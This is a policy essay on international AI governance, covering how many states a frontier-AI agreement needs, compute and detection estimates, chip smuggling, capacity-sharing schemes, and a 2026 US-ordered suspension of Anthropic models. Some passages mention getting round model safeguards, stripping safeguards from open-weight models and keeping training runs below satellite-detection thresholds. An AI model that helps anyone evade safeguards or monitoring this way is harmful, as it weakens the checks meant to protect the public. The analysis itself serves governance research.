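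A small group can also give others a reason to join. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-damaging chemicals, provided that once enough countries had signed, those that stayed out or broke the rules could face trade sanctions. As more countries joined, staying out became more expensive. The Kyoto Protocol limited the emissions of only 38 wealthy countries, so more than 150 others could leave the cuts to them. Anomaly thinks these incentives only partly explain the treaties' different results, because the ozone-damaging chemicals had cheap substitutes and fossil fuels did not.

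States would differ even more in how much they would lose by complying with an AI agreement. Most would lose little by giving up frontier training, since they do none, but would lose a good deal if they could no longer buy chips. Sanctions would probably work on these states, but would be less effective against a state that was close to building a frontier model and expected great military or economic benefits from it.

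Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in nearly all other states by offering access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, imposing sanctions. But they do not think the two powers could stop dangerous development by themselves. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. If these rough estimates are right, the number of states needed depends on how long the agreement has to last. Two years could be long enough to test a new generation of models or negotiate with more governments, but not for the halt that Scher and colleagues want, which might last decades.

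Blomquist and colleagues offer some historical support for starting gradually, since nuclear, aviation and food safety all began with national or regional rules and later developed international standards. They also warn that treating AI safety as a responsibility of all states could weaken the accountability of the few developers and governments with the most control over it.

### An illustrative calculation

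Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more. A chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, but achieves 40% of that in practice, does about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. Completing the smallest forbidden run in that time would therefore take about 29,000 chips.

Developers will need fewer chips to train equally capable models as they find more efficient training methods. In 2024, researchers from Epoch AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, efficiency nearly triples each year. Other estimates of the annual gain are far higher, partly because they also count better training data and the refinements developers make after the main training.

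If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer will need only a ninth as many chips after two years for an equally capable model. If it improves sixfold a year, the developer will need one thirty-sixth as many.

The effect on the number of states is harder to calculate, because no public source lists every country's chips. As a rough illustration, if the state ranked *n* in the world held 12.75 million ÷ *n*^2.5 chips as powerful as an Nvidia H100, the total would be about 17.1 million, with 75% in the first state and 13% in the second. Those shares are close to published estimates for the United States and China, but the distribution among the other states is invented.

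| When, and yearly efficiency gain | Chips for a 100-day run | Power | Cost at $30,000 a chip | States with enough chips (invented distribution) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 29,000 | 29 megawatts | $870 million | 11 |
| After two years, threefold | 3,200 | 3.2 megawatts | $96 million | 27 |
| After two years, sixfold | 800 | 0.8 megawatts | $24 million | 47 |

These counts assume that nobody buys more chips. If every state's holdings doubled in the two years, 36 states would have enough at the threefold rate and 63 at the sixfold rate.

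As more states acquire enough chips to host a forbidden run, the agreement could fail in more places. If each of these states had an independent 1% chance per year of hosting one, the chance of at least one forbidden run in a given year would be about 10% with 11 states and 38% with 47.

Detection would also become harder. Software has reliably spotted data centres above 10 megawatts in satellite images, and the first run in the table would need nearly three times that much power. The same run would fall below 10 megawatts within a year at the threefold rate, and within about seven months at the sixfold rate. An operator willing to train for longer could hide it sooner, since a 400-day run needs a quarter as many chips as a 100-day run.

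A recent model suggests that such small runs are realistic. Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model from January 2025 that they describe as near the frontier, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. By the same arithmetic, that would take about 1,200 chips running for 100 days. The figure excludes the failed runs and experiments that usually come before a successful run, so a newcomer would need more computation.

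The calculation may exaggerate the danger from small states in other ways. A country's chips may be scattered among universities, banks and cloud companies, and few countries have people who could run such a training project. Efficiency gains may also help large developers more than small ones. In 2025, Gundlach and colleagues could explain only a small part of past efficiency gains through experiments on small models, and found that much of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with scale. If this pattern continues, the number of chips a small developer needs will fall more slowly than the table suggests.

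A state with enough chips would also not necessarily have to sign the agreement. Chip suppliers could restrain some of the 47 states by refusing to sell them more or by making inspections a condition of sale. But the agreement would need the cooperation of states that already had enough chips or could get them elsewhere. That is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research on better algorithms as well as large training runs, although this would mean monitoring researchers in every country with the relevant expertise.

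### The lag of open-weight models

A government does not need to train a dangerous model if it can download one. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of model capabilities, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a gap of three months and 7 points, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

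A lag of a few months leaves little time to prepare for misuse, even though these estimates do not suggest that open-weight models are about to catch up with closed ones. If a closed model acquires a dangerous ability in January, an open-weight model might have it by May. Epoch AI's index measures general capability, though, so a particular ability could spread sooner or later than the average. The industry analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the same coding and agentic tasks as the closed models that had earned Anthropic most of its revenue.

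Both of these models come from Chinese companies, so an agreement that included China could set conditions for releasing such models, whereas one between the United States and its allies could not. An agreement on releases would need only the states with developers near the frontier, which are still few. Dealing with misuse after a release would require almost every state, and more people can afford to run capable models as prices fall. Gomes cites a Stanford estimate that the price of using a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

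### Smuggled chips and new hosts

Smuggling weakens the suppliers' control. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide the chips' destination. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, less than a fifth of the number needed for the first run in the table but more than enough for the same run two years later at the threefold rate.

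Even Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China is ten times the number needed for the first run. China is already a capable state, so the smuggling did not create a new one. But if that many chips could get past American export controls, a few thousand could probably reach a smaller country.

Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push AI development into places where nobody monitors it, and cites smuggling as evidence. The smuggling cases show that some buyers evade controls, but not that the controls made the world less safe overall, because nobody knows how many chips those buyers would have bought legally. Smuggled chips are also a small share of the world total.

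New data-centre hosts could also increase the number of governments whose participation matters. A 2024 census cited by Gomes found public cloud regions, each a group of data centres, in 39 countries, 30 of which offered AI chips. The United States and China together had 49 regions with these chips, and the rest of the world had 52. This split is much more even than the split in computing power because the census counts small and huge regions equally.

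Larger sites are spreading too. The planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi could power about 5 million H100s, enough for about 170 simultaneous runs like the first in the table. In 2025 OpenAI announced a site in northern Norway intended to hold 100,000 Nvidia chips, and Google announced a data-centre hub in Visakhapatnam, India, as part of a $15 billion investment. These announcements do not show how much the companies will build. In November 2026 Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, which could slow the spread if it became policy.

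An agreement on frontier AI may need the countries that host data centers, even if they do not build frontier AI themselves. If an American company runs a data center in Norway, the American government keeps some authority over the company, and the Norwegian government could not easily use the chips to train its own model. But inspectors would need Norway's permission to enter, so an agreement that covered the site would need both countries. Companies could also choose hosts for their lax rules, and Chesterman expects AI companies to look for more permissive jurisdictions when they can.

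### The expensive frontier

Supporters of a small agreement can reply that the newest systems will remain expensive even as older ones become cheap. Efficiency gains help the leaders too. If one developer has 290,000 chips and another has 2,900, and both become three times as efficient, the larger one still has 100 times as much effective computing power. The leaders are also buying more chips. The Epoch Brief reported that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. A small group of states might therefore continue to govern the most capable systems for years, even if dozens of other states could build systems that matched the frontier of two years earlier.

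This reply is convincing for dangers that depend on being ahead. If a government fears that a rival will gain a decisive military advantage from AI, it has much less to fear from a small state whose best model is two years old. A group that governs frontier AI would also see new dangers first, and could use the time before they spread to repair software or improve screening for pathogens.

The argument is less convincing for dangers that depend on reaching a fixed level of ability. If a model trained with 10²⁶ operations could help a novice make a biological weapon, an equally capable model could still do so after the leaders had moved on to 10²⁸. The small group would then have only delayed the danger. In the example, the number of chips needed falls from 29,000 to 800 in a little over three years at the threefold rate and in two years at the sixfold rate. If someone releases an equally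 capable open-weight model, the delay shrinks to a few months.

The leading countries' newer models might provide a defence, but other countries would benefit only if they could use it. As with smallpox, some governments would need outside help to protect themselves, and the leading countries' own safety would partly depend on providing that help.

An agreement among a few states therefore seems sufficient for the newest systems for a limited time, if it includes the United States, China and the main chip suppliers and covers the release of open-weight models. The case for wider membership strengthens as the abilities that worry governments become cheaper to reproduce.

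### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a yearly measurement of how much computing it takes to reproduce a particular dangerous ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. Current efficiency estimates mostly concern general performance. The measurement would have to include developers with a few thousand chips, since Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that small developers may improve more slowly than large ones. If the computing required fell threefold a year only for the largest developers, a small agreement could last much longer than the table implies.

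The experience of developers outside the United States and China would also help show how many members an agreement needs. Suppose a team in a third country used 3,000 chips to match a two-year-old frontier model. If the team had worked independently, the agreement would soon need many more members, but if it had started from an open-weight model or trained on a leading closed model's answers, tighter rules for the leading developers might be enough.

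A better count of chips would show how many states could already host a forbidden run. About a million frontier chips may never be traced to their owners, enough for more than 30 runs of 29,000 chips each. The danger would be much greater if those chips were in large groups than spread over thousands of small offices.

Incident reports could provide similar evidence about misuse if they recorded which model the attackers used, when its developer released it and where the attackers were. If most serious attacks involved new closed models, a few governments could prevent many of them by regulating their own companies. If most involved open-weight models more than a year old and came from countries outside the agreement, even perfect control of frontier models would prevent few of them.

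## Sharing capacity and access: the arrangements, their costs and their risks

If dangerous AI abilities become cheap enough for dozens of countries to acquire, the leading states will have their own reasons to help others test AI systems and defend against them. Some of that help is capacity sharing, which means transferring or pooling skills, compute, data or institutions so that more states can act for themselves. Other help comes through access arrangements, which set the terms on which a state may use models, compute or test results that another party owns and controls. If a government falls out with Washington or Beijing, it can keep the evaluators it has trained but may suddenly lose access to a model it rents.

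| Arrangement | What recipients get | Who can withdraw it | Help with evaluation or verification | Danger of spreading harmful abilities | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund | Money for skills, data and compute | Donors, by not renewing | Only if recipients spend it on testing or inspection | Low, unless it buys large clusters | $3 billion target |
| Training | Skills | Funders can end courses but not take back skills | Good, if courses cover testing and inspection | Low for most subjects | Low per person, but recurring |
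| Pooled compute | Time on shared chips | Host state, operator, chip suppliers | Testing open-weight models, re-running training samples | Rises as training becomes more efficient | About $30 million for 1,000 H100 chips, plus buildings and power |
| Access to closed models | Use of a model on the developer's terms | Developer and its government | Tests of behaviour; little evidence about training | Low while the developer monitors use | Fees or donated credits |
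| Open-weight models | A copy of the model | Nobody, once downloaded | Full examination of that model only | Highest, because nobody can recall copies | Free download; chips and staff to run it |
| Shared test results | Findings, sometimes with raw answers | Publishers can stop issuing new results | Good for evaluation, weak for verification | Low if publishers leave out hazardous details | Little beyond the original tests |

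### The dual-use problem

A technology is dual-use if it can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes. A model that finds flaws in a hospital's software can help the hospital repair them or help a criminal break in. *Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024) examines how this dilemma leads states with frontier AI to restrict access. Those states also have commercial interests to protect. The restrictions add to the exclusion of the people the paper calls the Global AI Majority, whose countries are mainly in Africa, Latin America, South and Southeast Asia and parts of Eastern Europe.

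The paper proposes three remedies:

- **Interest alignment** means finding terms that benefit both sides. For example, a capable state might offer computing time to countries that agree to report AI incidents.
- **Participatory architecture** means building institutions in which the excluded countries have a real part.
- **Safety assurance** means giving the capable states grounds to believe that wider access will not lead to harm.

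The paper considers options ranging from countries building their own models to structured access, in which people use a finished model under controls its provider sets. For the near term, it recommends better internet connections, national data infrastructure, AI education and stronger regional bodies.

Safety assurance is probably the remedy most likely to change a capable state's mind. But it would have a large state checking on a small one, perhaps by monitoring how it used donated chips, whereas normally small states want to check on large developers. If the recipient had to accept this while the donor's data centres stayed closed to inspectors, the arrangement would add to the inequality it was supposed to reduce. Interest alignment could help by making inspection mutual, though the donor would then have to give up more.

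### The $3 billion Global Fund

António Guterres proposed the largest of the capacity-sharing plans, a $3 billion Global Fund for AI, in New Delhi in February 2026 (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). Anews reported that the fund would help developing countries pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and what he called inclusive ecosystems. Guterres described the target as less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue, which is true only of companies with revenue above $300 billion.

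The UN Secretary-General's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". To leave the lowest tier, a country needs a "minimum irreducible capacity" in four areas: computing, data, skills and the ability to reuse models that others have trained. It also needs a national AI strategy and a national AI centre. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no such strategy. The report expects countries on the second tier to be able to participate effectively in international talks on AI governance. Evaluation is not one of the four areas, although a government could spend part of its skills budget on it.

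Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion that year. The Fund's $3 billion target is about 0.4% of that, though the two sums would buy different things, since the companies are mainly paying for data centres and the equipment inside them. If the Fund spent all its money on H100 chips at $30,000 each, it could buy 100,000, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff. The leading AI supercomputer of March 2025 had twice as many chips.

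If the same money were divided equally among 130 developing countries, each would get about $23 million. That would buy about 770 chips, far too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, or pay 30 analysts $100,000 a year each for more than seven years. The Fund would therefore do little to help countries catch up with the leading developers, but it could staff evaluation teams in most of the countries that lack them.

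So far the Fund is only a proposal. The UN's tracker, *Objective 5.9*, records the submission of the financing report as a completed milestone. The options in that report are all voluntary and include bonds, debt forgiveness and co-financing with development banks, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. In July 2026 Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for the Fund, as Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reported. In mid-September, dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026) still described the Fund as something he had called for. None of these sources mentions a government that has pledged money.

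The Fund will also soon lose its main advocate, Guterres, who is stepping down after a decade in office. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes his departure as coming at a critical moment for global AI governance. His successor could build on a smaller pool that several UN agencies already share, the Digital Cooperation Fund (2026), which has a funding window for AI governance.

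The Gates Foundation, a private funder, made a more definite promise in September 2026, when it pledged $1 billion over two years, according to 24 Chasa's *Бил Гейтс дава 1 млрд. долара*, a Bulgarian report based on the Associated Press. About $400 million is for education, $400 million for health, $100 million for agriculture and $100 million for data in languages that existing AI systems serve badly. The language data could help countries test foreign models as well as adapt them. The rest would mainly pay for using AI, and none of the four categories is evaluation or verification. The pledge is separate from the Global Fund, and the foundation has yet to spend most of it.

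### Dependence on large firms

Companies might contribute to the Fund in computing time, software and training rather than cash. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) argues that these contributions would reinforce the dependence that the UN wants to reduce. He has studied the UN's statements on AI since 2019 and finds that the UN consistently treats the spread of AI as necessary and relies on private investment to achieve it. A country might build its own data centre through a domestic company but still run it on Nvidia chips, Microsoft or Amazon cloud services and OpenAI models, so it would have more AI but hardly any more control over it.

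McNeil notes that the UN's Scientific Panel made much the same observation about countries that rely on foreign models and cloud services, but he criticizes it for not recommending reforms that would redistribute control. The Panel's mandate partly explains this omission, since it bars the Panel's reports from prescribing policy. McNeil also concedes that the UN cannot impose binding measures of this kind, so he mainly demands that it admit the contradiction between spreading AI and challenging the companies that dominate it.

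The Secretary-General's financing report, published a year before McNeil's article, offers a basis for replying to it. The report argues that countries without deliberate help risk becoming only consumers of technology designed elsewhere, or suppliers of resources for it. Basic local infrastructure would strengthen national autonomy, because governments and local firms could experiment with models and adapt them to their needs. Open and shared models would save them licence fees and the cost of building from scratch. On this view, a country with some engineers and chips of its own can at least choose between suppliers. Waiting for the market to become less concentrated would leave it just as dependent and with fewer skills.

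Which of the two is right depends largely on the form of the help. According to Tech.co's *Tech Giants Join US Government to Close AI Access Gap*, several American companies had already made offers of the kind McNeil criticises, including $10 million in Amazon cloud credits, $1 million of access to Anthropic's models and $120 million from Google for AI education. A ministry can spend cloud credits only with the company that issued them. If it builds a benefits system on them and the credits run out after two years, it has to pay that company's prices or move the system elsewhere at its own expense. With the same amount in cash, it could have chosen its supplier and paid engineers to make a later move possible.

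The Fund could reduce this danger by preferring cash to gifts in kind and refusing to pay for any system that works with only one supplier. This would also matter for governance, because officials whose services run on a company's gifts may hesitate to publish test results that embarrass the company.

### Training networks

Training has so far delivered more than any other form of capacity sharing. The UN-supported Global Network of Centres for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building grew out of a call by Saudi Arabia and Kenya. According to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026), 14 countries had nominated institutions by February 2026, including Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Guinea, India, Senegal, Trinidad and Tobago, and Vietnam. By July, more than 20 had done so. Each centre lists the services it can provide on an "offer sheet", and the network is preparing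 blueprints for countries without a centre.

A nominated institution may not have taught anyone yet. The clearest result speakers presented in February came from Women Elevate, a Saudi programme that one of the centres brought with it. Its head, Abdurrahman Habib, said that 6,000 women from 86 countries had finished its 26-hour online course within a year, towards a target of 25,000 in three years. He gave a completion rate of 89%, but 29,000 women had registered, so the rate presumably covers only those who started the course. The programme has also trained more than 300 women in Kenya's foreign ministry, which is more directly useful for negotiations.

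The 26-hour course ends with an introductory Microsoft certificate. It might help a diplomat follow a discussion of training limits, but it would not prepare her to audit a model, and her first qualification in AI would come from a company that a regulator might have to confront. Longer support is also available. The United Nations University says its AI network contributed to Cambodia's national AI strategy for 2025–2030.

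China has meanwhile founded an organisation outside the UN. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Xinhua says WAICO aims to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is beneficial, safe and fair, but reports no budget or programme of work.

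China has also announced 5,000 training places. If it divided them equally among WAICO's 28 other founders, each would get about 180, enough to make a difference to a small government if the courses were long and the graduates stayed in public service. But the announcement does not guarantee that officials will be trained, and the number does not indicate whether students would learn to use Chinese systems or to test them. Countries can take part in both networks, as Brazil, China and Kazakhstan do.

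### Teaching evaluation without teaching attack

Most of what foreign evaluators need to learn would not help them build dangerous systems, though a capable state might worry that it would. Someone who learns to draw a fair sample, write test questions in Amharic or recognise a memorised answer is no closer to training a frontier model, which would still take tens of thousands of chips. Counting chips and reading power meters are even safer skills to teach. Even an inspector who can follow a developer's training code could do little with that skill at home without a large data centre, although she might remember methods that the developer wants to keep secret.

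The testing skills closest to misuse are those needed to test for the most dangerous abilities. Testers have to try to get round a model's safeguards themselves to find out whether criminals could. They may also retrain a model or connect it to new tools to find out the most it can do, and a team with that experience could adapt an open-weight model for an attack. Test questions about biological weapons might show a reader which problems matter most.

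A training programme could deal with this by separating general methods from hazardous material. Every member could learn how to design tests, judge scores and examine another institute's report. A few vetted specialists could work on the hazardous tests inside a secure facility, without taking the questions out of it. Confidential computing could protect both sides' secrets in such a test, if the hardware withstood attack. But most states would again depend on a few trusted institutes for the results they care about most.

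The ability to evaluate AI systems can spread widely without spreading the ability to build frontier systems, mainly because access to chips still limits who can build them. That limit offers less protection against people who want to misuse an existing model, and the protection will weaken further as training becomes more efficient.

Money for such courses may be harder to find than permission to run them. Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026) summarises a white paper from the Emirates Foundation and others, which lists independent evaluation among the work that commercial investors are unlikely to support. The white paper adds that institutions take a decade to build, while most grants last one to three years. An evaluation team on a two-year grant would have to start seeking new funding soon after finishing its first serious test.

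### Pooled compute

Trained evaluators need chips to run open-weight models or repeat parts of a training run. Few small states could justify buying a cluster for this, because they would need it only occasionally. Chatham House suggests "compute coalitions", in which countries pool computing resources, infrastructure and expertise to depend less on the United States and China. It cites the European Union's AI Continent Action Plan and a Brazilian plan that supports 100 research projects with Latin American and African partners as examples. An African "AI factory" initiative is developing models in African languages and charges for its services in local currencies, which protects users if their currency falls against the dollar.

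These examples are mostly about developing and using AI, and some are plans rather than working data centres. In October 2026 the UN Development Programme and the GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, signed a partnership on African AI with access to compute as its stated priority (Whitehead, 2026, *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI*). The partnership is a step towards shared chips, but it does not yet give users any compute.

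Pooling chips could help considerably with verification. Suppose ten states contribute $3 million each and buy 1,000 H100s. An operator elsewhere has declared a training run of 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and inspectors want to repeat 1% of it. If each chip achieves 40% of a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the pool would take about 17 days, while a single state with 100 chips would take almost six months. The members would still need the operator to provide its code and weights, but they would no longer have to borrow computing power from one of the operator's rivals.

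The pool itself could eventually become dangerous. Today it would need almost eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so nobody would use it for a forbidden run of that size. But if training efficiency tripled each year, after two years the pool could produce an equally capable model in under 11 months. The members would therefore have to accept monitoring of their own cluster. Because ten governments would share it, though, any one of them would find it hard to hide a forbidden run from the other nine.

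Members also need protection from one another. The country that hosts the chips could disconnect the other members during a dispute, and the supplier's government could refuse to license replacements. Splitting the chips between two smaller sites in different countries would reduce the risk of disconnection at some extra cost, but it would not reduce the risk of being refused replacements.

### The June 2026 suspension

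Access to a closed model is quicker to arrange than a computing cluster, and a government can start testing within a day. The developer runs the model on its own chips, so a capable state does not have to hand over the weights. The developer also monitors what customers do and can block those who misuse the model. These advantages all depend on the developer keeping control of the model, and the developer has to obey its own government.

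On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic announced the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official had confirmed that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, including Americans, but kept its other models available.

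The government cited national security, but Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details. The company believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It considered the method narrow and argued that it revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic was defending its own product, and its account does not establish that the government had no better evidence.

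The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A small group of American cybersecurity firms had regained access to Mythos 5 the week before. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions. He described the two weeks of work with Anthropic as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

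Even a short suspension could ruin a foreign evaluator's test. Suppose a Norwegian institute had begun a six-week study of Fable 5 on 1 June. It would have lost access to the model after 11 days and regained it in July. If the safeguards had changed in the meantime, the two halves of the study would have tested different systems. Anthropic's statement included no exception for foreign governments or their institutes. Even Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test the model's safeguards before release, had no public guarantee of access.

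Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and concluded that the European Union needs its own AI, according to Sobhan. The episode is strong evidence that access can end without notice, but weaker evidence of how often this will happen, since Bloomberg called the order unprecedented. The same power can also protect other countries. If a model turned out to help attackers break into hospitals, most governments would want somebody to be able to switch it off. Anthropic itself supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided the law makes the process transparent and fair.

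An international agreement could protect evaluators while leaving the capable state able to suspend access. That state might promise to keep a few accredited institutes connected during a suspension, under tighter security, and to tell them the reason in confidence, so that they could help judge whether the danger was real. The promise would be hard to obtain, because Washington would have to let foreign specialists keep their access when it trusted foreigners least. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. If developers build such checks, a future government could cut off foreigners without inconveniencing Americans, which would make a suspension politically easier.

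### Open-weight models and their safety

No government can switch off a model that a ministry has downloaded to its own computers. For this reason, Gomes regards open-weight models as one of the main ways for countries in the Global South to gain their own AI capacity. These countries can run smaller versions on ordinary servers, keep their data within their borders and adapt the model to local languages. He expects restrictions without a supervised alternative to drive users to unapproved tools, foreign cloud companies or providers with less oversight.

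His evidence includes a 2025 survey by the consultancy Gartner, in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned public AI tools. The survey supports the claim that people get around bans, but it is not specifically about open-weight models, and an employee using an unapproved chatbot is much less dangerous than a criminal with an unmonitored model.

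The safety objection is that the developer of an open-weight model gives up the means to detect and stop misuse. If testers discover a dangerous ability a month after release, the developer can no longer withdraw the model. Gomes accepts that the benefits and dangers are inseparable. He acknowledges that restrictions can reduce real risks where a model's abilities are extreme, and does not claim that open models are intrinsically safe.

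He would therefore build the controls into the chips. Computers with suitable security features would keep a signed record of every training run above a certain size. The most capable models would run only on approved installations, and the chips would have to verify their compliance with the rules at intervals or lose some functions. Existing chips would stay outside the system for years.

The plan has two weaknesses that affect small states. First, removing a model's safeguards takes too little computing to reach the threshold at which the chips start keeping records. Gomes makes this criticism of the European Union's AI Act, but it also applies to his own first rule. Second, once a model runs only on approved installations, whoever grants the approval can withdraw it. For the most capable models, the plan would restore the power to cut off access that open weights were supposed to remove.

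Gomes tries to solve the second problem by dividing control of the switch. No government or company could activate it alone, and outsiders could audit a record of every decision. Regional authorities, perhaps under the African Union, the Southeast Asian group ASEAN or the South American bloc Mercosur, would check compliance and settle disputes. Smaller states could pool specialists in consortia like the regional registries that distribute internet addresses. This would be fairer than the arrangement that allowed the June suspension, but it needs the agreement of the American companies and government that control most chip design.

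The case for openness is much stronger for less capable models than for those near the frontier. A country that runs a three-year-old open model to advise farmers gains a tool that nobody can withdraw, and adds little to existing dangers. Releasing a model near the frontier permanently gives attackers the same abilities as defenders, who may be slower to use them. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a government has little time to tell whether a model is near the frontier.

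Open weights also have limits as a basis for governance. An institute can examine every part of an open-weight model, which makes the model excellent for training evaluators, but it learns little about a rival developer's closed system. The recipient keeps its copy but has no claim to the next version, which the developer may keep closed. Chatham House describes many countries as choosing between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. For these countries, independence from the United States may mean relying on the release policies of Chinese companies.

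### Shared test results

States can also share their findings about a model without sharing the model itself. If ten institutes each spend $200,000 testing a different system and publish the results, each gets $2 million worth of evidence, and governments without an institute get it all free. The public repository that signatories of the Paris Call have promised would work roughly like this, but only for non-sensitive results.

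Some of these results are useful to countries with no evaluators of their own. According to Khaleej Times, the Gates Foundation's 2026 Goalkeepers report found that leading speech-recognition systems make errors less than 6% of the time in English and more than 60% in Yoruba. A Nigerian regulator could raise that finding with a supplier without owning any AI chips, and the finding would not help an attacker.

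Published test results would be more useful if they included the questions and the model's answers, where these are harmless, as well as the score. Doctors in Addis Ababa could then re-mark the medical answers and see whether they agreed with the original examiners, much as signatories of the test-ban treaty can examine the seismic data themselves. But developers could train later models on the published questions, so institutes would have to release old questions and keep writing new ones.

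The results that matter most for security will probably stay secret. An institute that has found a way to get a model to design a weapon cannot publish the transcript, but a government may also hide a result because it embarrasses a national company. Other states could not tell whether a result was withheld for security or to avoid embarrassment. They could ask the institute to register each test before it begins, giving the model's name and the test's subject but no hazardous details. If no result followed, they would at least know which test to ask about.
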